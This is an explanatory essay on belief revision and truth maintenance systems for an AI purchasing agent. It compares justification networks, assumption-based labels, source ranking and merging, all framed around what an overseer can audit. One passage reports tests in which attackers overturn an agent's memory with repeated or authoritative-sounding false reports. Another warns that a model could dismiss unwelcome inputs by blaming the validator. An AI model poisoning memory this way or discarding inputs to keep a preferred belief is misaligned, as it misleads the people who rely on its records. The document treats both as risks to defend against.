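Harman and Gärdenfors both cite experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often kept believing it after its original basis was discredited. Doyle accepts this but replies that a useful program doesn't have to reason as people do. For oversight, the experiments support recording reasons. An agent that kept claiming the exemption because it had forgotten its connection to the certificate would have the same weakness, and its overseer would have no way to notice.

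Harman also holds that a person may keep a belief "in the absence of a special reason not to". Doyle answers that a network can express this principle as one more justification, which supports a statement unless someone has directly challenged it. With such a justification, d would stay in after the certificate had gone. That would be a bad policy for customs claims, but an overseer could at least see from the network that the exemption now rested only on the lack of a challenge, which a belief set containing d would not show.

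Gärdenfors objects on practical grounds that keeping track of sources is "intellectually extremely costly" and brings little benefit, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors doesn't analyze how much effort it takes. With the representation of entrenchment that Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed, a revision can take time exponential in the size of the base, even if the ranking never changes. Doyle also argues that if a ranking did contain all the information in the reasons, updating it would take about as much work as updating the reasons. Nebel's ranking of entries compares better with keeping reasons, since cut base revision takes polynomial time for simple facts and rules.

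Doyle's argument from convenience seems stronger. Each new inference comes with its own reason, but nobody starts with a complete ranking of claims. People prefer claims that are more recent, more specific or from a higher authority, but these guidelines often conflict or give no answer. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining them into one ranking is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many preferences into one. Arrow's theorem, a result from that field, suggests that no method will always do this well. Gärdenfors may be right about how often justifications fail for most of what a person believes, but certificates often expire.

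Gärdenfors also argues that recording reasons is superfluous because an entrenchment ranking already contains them. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and rain is Oscar's only reason to wear it. If they give up the belief about the rain, a suitable ranking makes them give up the belief about the hat too. Following Spohn, Gärdenfors considers defining α as a reason for β if giving up α means giving up β as well. By this definition, a is a reason for d. But Doyle shows that the definition fails for a belief with several independent reasons, such as q. Giving up only a or only b leaves q in place because the other still supports it. The definition therefore counts neither as a reason for q, and an auditor who asked why the company may use the supplier would get no answer.

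Doyle also tries the opposite translation, from reasons to rankings. He suggests that β could rank at least as high as α if removing all the reasons for β also removes α. This places d below a, as it should. However, it does not rank a and q relative to each other, because removing all the reasons for either one does not remove the other. AGM's entrenchment requires any two sentences to be comparable. Doyle offers the idea only as a possible starting point.

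Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent. Equivalent theories can still be very different to read, which matters for oversight. A justification directly records that d depends on a, whereas an auditor reading a ranking would have to infer this from the fact that "a or d" is no more entrenched than a. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that the operators of postulate-based theories are ill-defined once a theory takes account of the arguments behind beliefs, but an overseer can prefer recorded reasons without accepting that claim.

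### Withdrawing a reason and giving up a belief

AGM contraction by a guarantees that the system stops believing a, whereas withdrawing a justification removes only one reason for believing it. If a second registry also lists the certificate, the system still believes a. An overseer who discovers that a source is unreliable should therefore withdraw the justifications that came from it, but one who wants the system to stop asserting a, whatever the reasons for it, needs contraction.

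A justification network can imitate contraction in two ways, which give different results for a derived conclusion such as q. Doyle's method removes all the reasons for q but keeps the certificate, the audit and the exemption. Shapiro's method removes underlying assumptions until q is out, so it loses a and b and, as a result, d. For a suspension, adding an exception to the out-list is better than either method.

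If a loses its only reason, the three kinds of store compare as follows:

| | Belief set | Belief base | Justification network |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Depends on the ranking | Stays, because b and a rule imply it | In, with b as its support |
| d | Depends on the ranking | Goes | Out, with a recorded as the missing support |
| If a returns | Everything that the system lost comes back | d follows again | d comes back in |
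| Consequences that nobody has derived | Included | Implied | Absent |

The last row shows the network's main weakness. If the writer had never recorded the audit as a reason for q, q would go out when a did, even though b and the company's rules still implied it. A belief base would keep q, but the system would have to work out the consequences again. The network still seems better as the main record for an audit, because it shows why the exemption was dropped. A company could also keep its rules in a belief base and use it from time to time to look for conclusions the network has missed.

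An auditor may also ask about the past, such as why the agent claimed the exemption in March, but the labels show only the present. According to Beck, Doyle's original system had no explicit way to remove a justification. One workaround is to add an extra node, called a switch, to the justification's out-list, so that entering the switch as a premise disables the justification. Reinstating the justification requires adding a copy with a new switch, and Beck objects that this inflates the knowledge base. His own procedure deletes the justification and any node that appears nowhere else in the network. An auditor would probably prefer the workaround, because the disabled justification stays in the store and its switch can carry a date and the name of whoever entered it.

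## Assumption-based truth maintenance

A justification network labels every statement in or out, so it represents only one view of the supplier at a time. If the program accepts the regulator's version, the tariff exemption is labeled out, and the label does not show that the exemption would hold if the registry were right. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposed labeling each statement with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. An assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) can therefore keep the registry's version and the regulator's version side by side.

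### Assumptions, environments and labels

De Kleer separates an assumption, which is a decision to take something as given, from the statement it supports. The supplier example needs three assumptions:

- A: the registry is right about the certificate.
- B: the auditor is right about the audit.
- R: the regulator is right about the certificate.

As before, the store's only premises are that each source made its report. A then justifies a, B justifies b, and R justifies ¬a. The company's rules justify q and d as before. Together, a and ¬a justify a contradiction, written ⊥.

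An environment is a set of assumptions, and a statement holds in it if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A nogood is an environment in which ⊥ holds, and any environment that contains a nogood is also a nogood. A context is a consistent environment together with everything that holds in it. A statement's label lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. The ATMS keeps the environments for ⊥ in a separate list of nogoods.

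| Statement | Environments | In words |
|---|---|---|
| a | {A} | The certificate is valid if the registry is right |
| b | {B} | The supplier passed its audit if the auditor is right |
| q | {A}, {B} | The supplier may be used if either the registry or the auditor is right |
| d | {A} | The exemption applies if the registry is right |
| ¬a | {R} | The certificate is not valid if the regulator is right |
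| ⊥ | {A, R} | The registry and the regulator cannot both be right |

Three assumptions form eight environments, counting the empty one. Two of these environments, {A, R} and {A, B, R}, are nogoods, so six remain. Of the six, {A, B} and {B, R} are maximal, meaning that adding the missing assumption to either would cause a contradiction.

| Statement | If the registry and the auditor are right, {A, B} | If the auditor and the regulator are right, {B, R} |
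|---|---|---|
| a | Holds | Does not hold, and ¬a does |
| b | Holds | Holds |
| q | Holds | Holds |
| d | Holds | Does not hold, and neither does ¬d |

The supplier may be used in both cases, so the purchasing agent can place its order before anyone settles the dispute, and only the customs form has to wait. The ATMS shows which decisions depend on the choice between the two environments, but it does not make that choice.

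### Updating a label

When the reasoning program sends a new justification, the ATMS works out the label of the conclusion from the labels of the statements that support it. Suppose the company adds a rule that a manager must sign the order (s) if the supplier may be used but its certificate is not valid. The justification for s then needs both q and ¬a.

1. Combine the environments. The ATMS takes one environment from each supporting statement's label, in every possible way, and merges them. The label of q is {A}, {B} and the label of ¬a is {R}, so the results are {A, R} and {B, R}. If a conclusion has several justifications, the ATMS does this for each and pools the results.
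2. Discard supersets. Neither result contains the other here, so both stay. A rule that needed q and b would give {A, B} and {B}, and the ATMS would drop {A, B} because B is enough by itself.
3. Discard anything that contains a nogood. This removes {A, R} and leaves s with the label {B, R}.
4. Pass on the change. If the label is new, the ATMS recomputes the labels of whatever depends on it. If the conclusion is ⊥, its environments become nogoods, and the ATMS removes them and their supersets from every label.

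A correct label has four properties.

| Property | Meaning | A label that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The statement holds in every environment listed | {A}, {B}, {R} for q, because R gives no reason to use the supplier |
| Consistent | No environment listed is a nogood | {A, R}, {B, R} for s |
| Complete | Every consistent environment in which the statement holds contains one that is listed | {A} for q, because it omits the audit |
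| Minimal | No environment listed contains another | {A}, {B}, {A, B} for q |

As de Kleer notes, the ATMS can ensure these properties only for the assumptions and justifications it has received so far. If the writer never recorded that a passed audit is enough, the label {A} for q would count as complete, and an overseer would wrongly conclude that the approval depended on the certificate.

Loops cause no special difficulty. In the earlier example of an approved list, the supplier's place on the list and q support each other. Propagating an environment round this loop produces the same environment or a superset, which adds nothing, so the loop alone can never give either statement a label. The labels also do not depend on the order in which justifications arrive, so two purchasing agents with the same assumptions and justifications have the same labels. Doyle's system could not guarantee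 this.

The basic ATMS has this regularity because it leaves out Doyle's out-lists, so it needs another way to express exceptions. The company could add an assumption N, that the supplier is not suspended, to both justifications for q. The label of q would then be {A, N}, {B, N}, and if the supplier were suspended, the company would reason without N.

### Contradictions and changes of context

The ATMS can store both a and ¬a without everything following from them, because it draws no conclusions from a nogood. The contradiction affects only conclusions that need both A and R. In de Kleer's view, the system should not combine two assumptions that contradict each other, but it can keep working out what follows from each. The agent could calculate the tariff it would owe if the regulator is right and still keep the registry's version. SNeBR, which is also assumption-based, has a second safeguard.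 According to Shapiro, it uses a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

Changing context takes little computation because the labels already cover every context. A statement holds in an environment if that environment contains at least one of the environments in the statement's label. The agent changes no labels when it moves from {A, B} to {B, R}. It checks d, finds that {B, R} does not contain {A}, and stops claiming the exemption. De Kleer's program gives each assumption one position in a string of bits, which makes this check very fast. According to de Kleer, the only direct way to change an assumption in Doyle's system was to introduce a contradiction. The program could not remove the contradiction afterwards or return to an earlier state.

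An overseer can use the same labels to find which statements would lose support if the registry were wrong. These are the statements whose environments all contain A, here a and d. If she wants the system to stop asserting q, Shapiro's account implies that she must give up at least one assumption in each environment of q's label, here both A and B. This is kernel contraction applied to assumptions instead of entries, with the company's rules held fixed.

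If the regulator withdraws its notice, the simplest response is to work in an environment without R, which the agent can reverse at any time. The company could instead declare {R} a nogood, which would empty the label of ¬a and leave {A, B} as the only maximal environment. But a nogood is permanent, so if the regulator reissued the notice, the writer would have to create a new assumption. De Kleer advises against deleting the justification. If the justification had contributed to a nogood, deleting it would require the ATMS to restore any larger nogoods it had discarded as redundant, and every label might change.

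### Why labels can grow exponentially

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments. De Kleer still considered 1,000 assumptions practical, because labels list only the smallest environments and most contradictions involve few assumptions. But labels can still become very large when the ATMS combines environments. Suppose an order has to meet 20 conditions, and two sources independently confirm each one. That takes only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications, but the label for "the order meets all the conditions" has to list every way of choosing one source per condition, which gives 2²⁰ environments, or more than a million. The ATMS can't discard any of them, because none contains another.

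*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) calls this problem label explosion. The order needs only a tiny fraction of its 2⁴⁰ environments to produce a label no overseer could read, even if de Kleer is right that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every possible environment.

One remedy is to focus on some environments. Forbus and de Kleer (1988), in *Focusing the ATMS*, describe a program that helps design computer chips. If the designers switch from one chip technology to another, the old design is still consistent, so an ordinary ATMS-based program keeps elaborating it. Forbus and de Kleer let the reasoning program name a focus environment and run only the rules whose conditions hold in it, so the ATMS receives fewer assumptions and justifications. They tested this on six problems in formal logic. Running rules whenever their conditions were jointly consistent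 worked about as well as requiring the conditions to hold in the focus environment, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having focus environments and from routines that respond when a focus becomes contradictory.

Focusing makes oversight harder. If the purchasing agent focuses on {A, B}, it doesn't work out what follows from the regulator's notice, so an overseer who looks at {B, R} may find very little there. For a dispute this small, the agent should probably focus on each maximal environment in turn.

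DeCoste and Collins compress labels instead. Their system can treat a derived statement as an assumption, so that later labels include that statement rather than everything beneath it. If each of the 20 conditions becomes an assumption, the order's label shrinks from over a million environments to one. Answering a query then takes more work, because the system must first determine which of the new assumptions follow from the environment being queried. An overseer also has to look up the sources that confirmed the conditions, since the short label lists only the conditions themselves.

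A third approach is to set a fixed limit. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks changes that language models propose to cloud infrastructure. It allows 64 observations, 64 environments per label and six observations per derivation. When a label is full, the system leaves out any new environment that would not replace a larger one, and records that it has reached the limit. This sacrifices completeness but not soundness, so the system may refuse an action that the evidence supports. Refusing is the safer error for cloud infrastructure, but a missing environment could mislead an overseer about what a conclusion depends on. A belief store with such a limit should show next to the label when its list of environments is incomplete.

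The company also has to decide how much each assumption covers. If A meant that the registry is right about all 500 suppliers it lists, a notice about one supplier would make A and R incompatible, and every other certificate would lose its support in {B, R}. Using a separate assumption for each listing avoids this. It adds hundreds of assumptions, but labels should stay short if most conclusions depend on only a few.

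### Comparison with a single context

For simple rules without exceptions, an ATMS and a single-context system give the same answers. McAllester compares their costs.

| | Single-context system | ATMS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Grows in proportion to the network | Exponential in the worst case |
| Speed | At most linear time for each question | Fast once the labels exist, but building them can take exponential time |
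| What an overseer sees for d | Out, because a is out | Holds if the registry is right |
| What an overseer sees of the conflict | The side the program accepted | Both sides, and what depends on each |

The ATMS in effect works out the answers to all possible questions in advance. This is useful if labels stay small and people ask about many different sets of assumptions. McAllester was sceptical about using it for general search, and knew of no evidence that it could list all the solutions to a problem faster than ordinary backtracking. For a purchasing agent, most questions concern the version of events it currently accepts, and a single context handles those well. The ATMS is most useful for disputed entries, where an overseer needs to see what each answer would change.

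A label is less useful for explaining a conclusion because, as Shapiro points out, it gives the underlying assumptions without the steps in between. The label {A} shows that the exemption depends on the registry, but it omits the reason, which is that a valid certificate brings an exemption. De Kleer's program stores each statement's justifications alongside its label, so an overseer could consult both.

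### From circuit diagnosis to language models

De Kleer developed the ATMS partly out of frustration with existing tools for problems such as finding faults in electronic circuits. His earlier program LOCAL assumed that each component worked, predicted the circuit's behaviour from models of the components, and compared the predictions with measurements. If they disagreed, at least one of the components involved had to be faulty. Suppose one measurement makes {X, Y} a nogood and another makes {X, Z} a nogood. Then a fault in X alone would explain both measurements, and so would faults in both Y and Z. The program could then choose the measurement that would reveal most about the components not yet verified. The supplier example has the same structure, with sources in place of components.

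The ATMS suits diagnosis because engineers want the smallest sets of faults that explain what they observe. McAllester adds that they often consider only single faults and then don't need the full system. Almeida and Casals say that most early belief revision programs ran only on toy examples, but they name GDE, a diagnostic system that de Kleer and Williams built on the ATMS, as one of the few that reached real use.

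He and Yu's system applies the same ideas to language models. In their main example, a database's primary server stops responding. If it has crashed, a standby server should take over. But if a network fault has cut it off, a takeover would leave two servers acting as the primary. Signed observations from monitoring equipment serve as the assumptions. A language model may propose a diagnosis, but it must submit the whole derivation, and a fixed program accepts only steps that apply a written rule. This check excludes many irrelevant reasons but not false observations, because a signature proves only where an observation came from.

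The program also counts how many derivations rest on entirely separate evidence. Suppose three derivations use the observation pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any two of them share an observation, so they count as one independent derivation. In contrast, q has two independent supports, because {A} and {B} do not overlap. But separate assumptions do not guarantee separate evidence. If the auditor had passed the supplier only because the registry listed its certificate, one mistake in the registry would undermine both supports. To address this, He and Yu require a map of which observations could fail together, so the guarantee depends on the map's accuracy.

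In a pilot with 40 cases, strict checking blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 needed repairs. He and Yu then let models correct rejected derivations and request further measurements. In later tests, the system approved no unsafe actions as long as its modelling assumptions held, though He and Yu labelled the benchmark cases themselves. Another test supports leaving the search for derivations to an outside component. With 80 or more background rules and derivations two to four steps deep, the trusted program's own search reached its limits and approved none of eight cases. When an outside component submitted only the relevant derivations, the program checked them in 0.07 to 0.28 milliseconds.

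*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more modest use of an ATMS, to check other software. A ledger records the evidence behind each research claim, and a test script compares how the ledger, an ATMS and a justification network respond to the same change. The ledger exactly matches an ATMS only within a single context, and only if new information never removes a conclusion. The ledger has no nogoods, so it cannot record that two pieces of evidence are incompatible.

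## When two validated inputs contradict each other

The registry's listing asserts a and the regulator's notice asserts ¬a, and both passed the admission check. AGM revision settles the conflict by order of arrival, because the Success postulate makes the system accept whatever comes in last. The store ends up with ¬a if the notice arrives second and a if the listing does. Two purchasing agents could therefore receive the same two messages in different orders and disagree about the certificate. The problem gets worse if the registry sends out its whole list every night, because each copy counts as new input and overrides the notice again.

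The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic revision postulates. Theories of non-prioritized revision drop it. New input then has no automatic priority over old beliefs, so these theories need another way to handle conflicts between the two.

### Contradiction or change over time

Some apparent contradictions disappear once each statement has a date. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon reserve "revision" for new information about a world that has not changed. An "update" records a change in the world, such as a pay rise in a salary database.

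Revision and update follow different logics. In the encyclopedia's example, someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine, but she should not conclude this if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. Both reports are compatible with her old beliefs, so under AGM's Vacuity postulate she would keep all of those beliefs and rule out the magazine in either case. That is correct for the first report, which calls for a revision, but not for the second, which calls for an update because what is on the table has changed.

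Katsuno and Mendelzon remedy this by attaching a time to each sentence. "The certificate is valid on 1 March" and "the certificate is not valid on 10 April" can both be true, and the company can still claim the exemption on goods it imported in March. But if the regulator writes that the certificate was void from the day of issue, the notice contradicts the March listing too.

The writer therefore has to record both when a statement holds and when it arrived. The store also needs a persistence rule, for example that a certificate stays valid until it expires unless a source reports a change. A revocation dated 10 April is such a report, so nobody has to reject the listing.

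Treating every conflict as a change would be a mistake. If the writer dated each statement by its arrival, it would record a registry error as a certificate that was valid until April, and an overseer would never learn of the error. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) also found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

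### Choosing one side

Suppose from here on that both sources refer to the same day. The supplier passed its audit, so it may be used under every option. If the supplier may be used but its certificate is not valid, a manager must sign. The table shows how the main options affect this rule and the tariff exemption.

| What the company does | Certificate | Exemption | Manager's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
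| Keeps the newer statement (the notice came last) | Not valid | Not claimed | Required |
| Keeps the newer statement (the listing came last) | Valid | Claimed | Not required |
| Ranks the regulator above the registry | Not valid | Not claimed | Required |
| Accepts neither statement | No view | Not claimed | Not required |
| Marks the certificate "told both" | Told both | Told true | Told true |
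| Works out both versions | Depends on the source | Applies if the registry is right | Required if the regulator is right |

Last-write-wins, which keeps the statement that arrived last, is the simplest rule to build. It works well if every message reports the latest state of affairs, but it fails when a copy of an old record arrives late.

If the sources are ranked, the result no longer depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. The ranking has to vary by subject, since a regulator may be the best authority on certificates and a poor one on a supplier's address. Ranking can't resolve a disagreement between two registries of equal rank, and it doesn't protect against a mistake by the top source. If the regulator's clerk mistyped the certificate number, the system would accept the wrong number.

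Credibility-limited revision first decides whether to accept the input at all. It uses a set C of credible sentences:

K ? φ = K \* φ if φ is in C, and K ? φ = K otherwise

David Makinson's screened revision, one way to define C, protects a core of beliefs. The system accepts an input only if the input is consistent with the core, and it never gives up a core belief to accept one. If the company puts the registry's listings in the core, the system rejects the notice and continues to claim the exemption. If the core contains only the company's rules, the system accepts the notice.

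C contains sentences, not reports, so whether ¬a is credible cannot depend on who asserts it. If C is whatever can pass the admission check, it contains both a and ¬a, and the newer statement again replaces the older one. Rejecting an input also leaves K unchanged, so an overseer could not tell from the beliefs that the regulator had written. The store therefore needs a separate log of rejected inputs.

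Selective revision can accept part of an input. It applies a function f that weakens the input before an ordinary revision, so K ∘ φ = K \* f(φ). Suppose the regulator also states in its notice that the supplier failed its audit, so the input is ¬a ∧ ¬b. If the company trusts the regulator on certificates but not on audits, f could return only ¬a, and the supplier would stay approved. This helps with long documents but does little for a notice with one short claim.

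### Accepting neither side, or recording both

A belief base can hold a and ¬a for a moment while the system decides what to do. Consolidation then restores consistency by contracting by the contradiction itself:

A! = A ÷ ⊥

The encyclopedia defines semi-revision as adding the input and then consolidating, so the input can be removed just as the old entries can. In the supplier's base, the only minimal contradictory set is {a, ¬a}, and the system can remove a, ¬a or both. The order of arrival no longer matters because both statements are in the base with equal status, but the system still needs a way to choose between them.

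Removing both inputs seems cautious if the company has no reason to prefer either source, but the company would lose a safeguard when the certificate is most in doubt. The agent would rightly stop claiming the exemption, but it would also stop asking for the manager's signature, because that rule applies only if the store contains ¬a. The company could avoid this by rewriting the rule to require a signature unless the certificate is accepted as valid. Removing both also lets any source that passes the admission check remove an entry by contradicting it.

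In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a way for a question-answering computer to keep contradictory data. Each statement is marked true, false, both or neither, depending on what the computer's sources have reported. The statement about the certificate would be marked "both", whichever message came first.

Belnap's logic also stops a contradiction from implying everything. It rejects the step from "a or x" and ¬a to x, because a and ¬a can both be true, in which case "a or x" may be true only because a is. But a store needs the same step for ordinary work. If the rule a → d means "not a, or d", then d no longer follows from a and the rule. q doesn't follow from the audit result either, although nobody disputes the audit.

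A designer can avoid this by treating the company's rules as inference steps, like the justifications in a truth maintenance system. Then d becomes "told true" because the computer has been told a, and the need for a signature becomes "told true" because it has been told ¬a. The agent would claim the exemption as if the certificate were valid and also ask a manager to sign as if it were invalid. An overseer who looked up only the exemption would see no sign of a dispute. The store therefore has to show that a is disputed alongside every conclusion that depends on it.

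The value "both" also treats a rumour and a signed notice alike. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose a finer record for language models that check software. It grades the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately, each as absent, weak or strong. It also grades what each piece of evidence rests on:

- Model: only a language model's own judgment.
- Located: a concrete record that people can inspect.
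- Applicable: a record that someone has confirmed fits this case.
- Corroborated: agreement among independent sources.
- Checked: validation by a deterministic tool, by inspecting the source code or by a human audit.

The regulator's notice would be "located" once the store had a copy, and "applicable" once somebody confirmed that it named the right certificate. Mitchell and Wang grade the evidence for and against a claim separately. If both sides shared one grade, a strong but unchecked guess by the model in favour and a weak but checked finding against would make the whole entry look checked. Their design has no implementation yet, so nobody knows whether models can assign the grades reliably.

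Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a reasoner on Belnap's idea in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. It queries a language model twice about each statement, once on whether the model can verify it and once on whether the model can refute it. For "America was discovered in 1492", the model could do neither. On two sets of factual questions, using two verdicts instead of one raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, by about 6 percentage points. The method gives no answer when the model can both verify and refute a statement, or can do neither, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions.

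Allen and colleagues also applied the reasoner to a knowledge base about medicines, with 228 entered statements and 712 derived ones. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to serious medical errors, such as a derived conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions stayed local and the rest of the knowledge base remained usable. Each contradiction pointed to an error that somebody needed to correct, which is a good argument for an overseer against resolving conflicts automatically.

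### Merging, and sources that copy each other

Belief merging treats the sources as equals and looks for the result closest to all of them. In the standard framework, by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, the result must also satisfy integrity constraints, which are conditions that no source can override. The company's rules could serve as constraints. One common method works in three steps:

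1. List the possible situations that satisfy the constraints.
2. For each situation, count how many basic statements would have to change to make each source's claim true, and add up these distances.
3. Accept whatever holds in all the situations with the smallest total.

Suppose a commercial supplier directory also lists the certificate as valid.

| Situation | Registry: a | Directory: a | Regulator: ¬a | Total |
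|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate valid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certificate not valid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The smaller total is 1, so the store accepts a and the agent claims the exemption. But if the directory imports its data from the registry, there is only one record in favour of a, the totals are 1 and 1, and the store reaches no conclusion about the certificate. An overseer who saw only "two sources to one" would have no reason to doubt the result.

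Constraints matter when the sources disagree about several things at once. Suppose an exemption applies exactly when two conditions both hold. One source reports that both hold and the exemption applies. Another reports that only the first holds, and a third that only the second does, so both reject the exemption. Voting on each statement separately would accept both conditions but reject the exemption, which breaks the rule. Merging considers only situations that obey the rule. Each of the three situations the sources describe has a total of 4 differences from the reports, and the situation in which neither condition holds has 5. The store therefore accepts that at least one condition holds and takes no view on the exemption.

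Merging cannot settle the original dispute between one registry and one regulator, because one of the framework's postulates forbids favouring either of two conflicting sources if each claim satisfies the constraints. Giving the regulator more weight would break the tie, but it would amount to ranking the sources.

Another method minimises the largest distance instead of the sum. With the directory included, the largest distance is 1 in both situations, so the store records no belief either way, however many copies of the listing exist. However, one mistaken source could block a claim that a hundred independent sources confirmed.

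It seems better to keep the sum but count only independent sources, which requires knowing where each source got its information. If the store records that the directory took its entry from the registry, a program can count the two as one. Often, though, the record will be incomplete, or one source will depend only partly on another. An auditor may have inspected the factory but relied on the registry for the certificate number, so it would be wrong to count the auditor and the registry as either one source or two.

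### Replacing votes with probabilities

Probabilities let us give more weight to more reliable sources. If a source reports correctly with probability r, its report of a multiplies the odds of a by r / (1 − r), and its report of ¬a divides them by the same number. The order of the reports does not matter.

If the registry's reliability is 0.9, the regulator's is 0.98, and the starting odds are even, the listing multiplies the odds by 9 and the notice divides them by 49. The odds are then 9 to 49, or a 16 percent probability that the certificate is valid. This method is as vulnerable to copies as voting is, because if the system counts the directory's copy as a separate report, the odds become 81 to 49 and the probability rises to 62 percent.

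Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested one such memory system, called Nous. For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every value it has encountered. Singh first tested it on three conversations and 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory over long conversations. Replacing the probabilities with last-write-wins made almost no difference. A language model judge accepted 69.6 percent of the answers with probabilities and 72.5 percent without, while a stricter word-matching score was 36.8 with them and 36.3 without. Singh attributes this to the fact that most LoCoMo facts appear only once, or the questions need only the latest value, so there is hardly any conflicting evidence to weigh.

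To resolve conflicts well, the method needs information about which sources are more reliable. In a simulation where every report was equally reliable, it scored 67 and last-write-wins scored 74. When the reliabilities differed and were available to the method, it scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.

Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording, giving "I think" a lower value than "confirmed". Across 60 written scenarios, excluding a deliberately misleading group, Nous scored 100, last-write-wins scored 67, and a language model that read all the statements in order scored 90. In the misleading group, where the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, Nous scored 0 and last-write-wins scored 42. Singh had built the link between confidence and truth into the other scenarios, so the perfect score shows that the arithmetic works. It is weak evidence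 about real documents, because official notices tend to sound equally confident when they are wrong.

Wording is also easy to fake. When Singh phrased false statements in an authoritative style, the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore uses the lower of two values, one based on the wording and one based on the channel the statement came through. The next table shows how often false statements overturned a belief that rested on four trusted reports.

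| Rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority row is another case of the copies problem, but here an attacker makes the copies. The cap holds for any number of reports as long as the channel's reliability is at most 0.5, and it fails above about 0.55. It also depends on each channel having the right reliability value, which Singh assumes in the tests. The cap fails completely if the attacker's statement passes through a trusted tool and is given that tool's reliability.

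The cap also blocks true corrections. When a reliable source had to use a channel with a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. The formula also suggests that when there are only two possible values, a report with a reliability below 0.5 counts against its own claim, so an attacker could discredit a true statement by repeating it through an untrusted channel. A designer should probably give such reports no weight.

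*Belief Memory* seems at first to contradict Singh's result on LoCoMo. Its system, BeliefMem, gives each candidate conclusion a score. Keeping only the most likely candidate cut the system's word-matching score on LoCoMo from 42.4 to 22.6. Showing the model all the candidates without their scores gave 28.5, so the candidates' scores appear to help.

BeliefMem's scoring rule may explain the difference. New support of strength Δ raises a candidate's score p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. With p = 0.7 and Δ = 0.8, the new score is 0.94. But when an observation supports a competing candidate, the old candidate's score drops to 0.25, however much evidence supported it, and a new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. After the regulator's notice, the score of a would be 0.25 and that of ¬a at least 0.7. If the registry then repeated its listing with a strength of 0.8, the score of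 a would rise to 0.85 and that of ¬a would drop to 0.25.

The newest statement therefore always ranks first, as it does under last-write-wins, although the older one stays visible. The scores may help on LoCoMo largely because the model can use them to identify the latest candidate. That would fit Singh's finding that the benchmark's questions usually require only the latest value.

In a test with household tasks, researchers planted 102 strongly wrong conclusions in memory, then supplied a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that kept a single conclusion. This supports keeping the alternatives. However, *Belief Memory* describes its scores as a language model's confidence, not as calibrated probabilities, so an overseer should not read a score of 0.94 as a 94 percent chance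 of being right.

### Keeping both versions and asking a person

An assumption-based system can put off choosing between the inputs by working out separately what follows if each source is right. The idea goes back at least to 1976 work by Shapiro and Wand, which *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes as recording the hypotheses behind each assertion to keep contradictory contexts apart and trace where a contradiction came from.

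But the number of combinations doubles with each unresolved dispute, and a customs form has room for only one answer. The company can ask a person. The agent should ask only if a pending action depends on the answer, and should show both reports, their dates and what would change depending on the answer. But the person may know no more than the two sources, or may answer after the form is due. The company therefore needs a default until the dispute is settled, preferably the action that is easier to reverse. For example, if the company can reclaim an overpaid tariff later, the agent should pay now.

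### Treating the validator as fallible

A contradiction between validated inputs shows that something went wrong, but the source may not be at fault. The regulator may have made a mistake, or the notice may be a forgery that the admission check failed to catch. The store can represent the second possibility by treating "the check was right to pass this notice" as a separate assumption. The entry ¬a then depends on two assumptions, that the regulator is right and that the check was right.

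If the notice is forged, this lets the company withdraw the assumption about the check and keep trusting the regulator's genuine notices. It also makes large corrections easier. Suppose the company discovers that its signature check accepted forgeries for a week in April. If every entry from that week depends on an assumption about the check, withdrawing that assumption removes all the entries that have no other support.

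One objection is that this leads to a regress, because the evidence against the check must itself have passed some check, which could also be wrong. In practice the company can stop at the bare record that the check returned "pass" on a certain date, which is rarely disputed.

The more serious worry is that a language model could use the validator's fallibility as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome input. A model inclined to believe a could resolve every conflict by deciding that the check had failed on the notice. Only the overseer, or a fixed program following a written rule, should therefore be able to withdraw the assumption that a check worked.

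As with assumptions about sources, scope matters. A single assumption about the whole check would be too broad, but a separate one for each input would make the April correction laborious. Each entry could depend on two assumptions, one about the version of the check and one about the individual input. With assumptions scoped this way, the case for treating the validator as fallible seems strong, because the alternative is to leave a known possibility of error out of the record.

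### Who sets the ranking, and whether the overseer always wins

With most of these methods, someone still has to decide which sources to trust more. The purchasing department knows the suppliers best, but it also benefits from the exemption. A compliance department would be a better choice, and it should write the ranking before a dispute arises, so that nobody can rank the sources to get the result they want. Measured error rates can help with the ranking if the company later learns which source was right.

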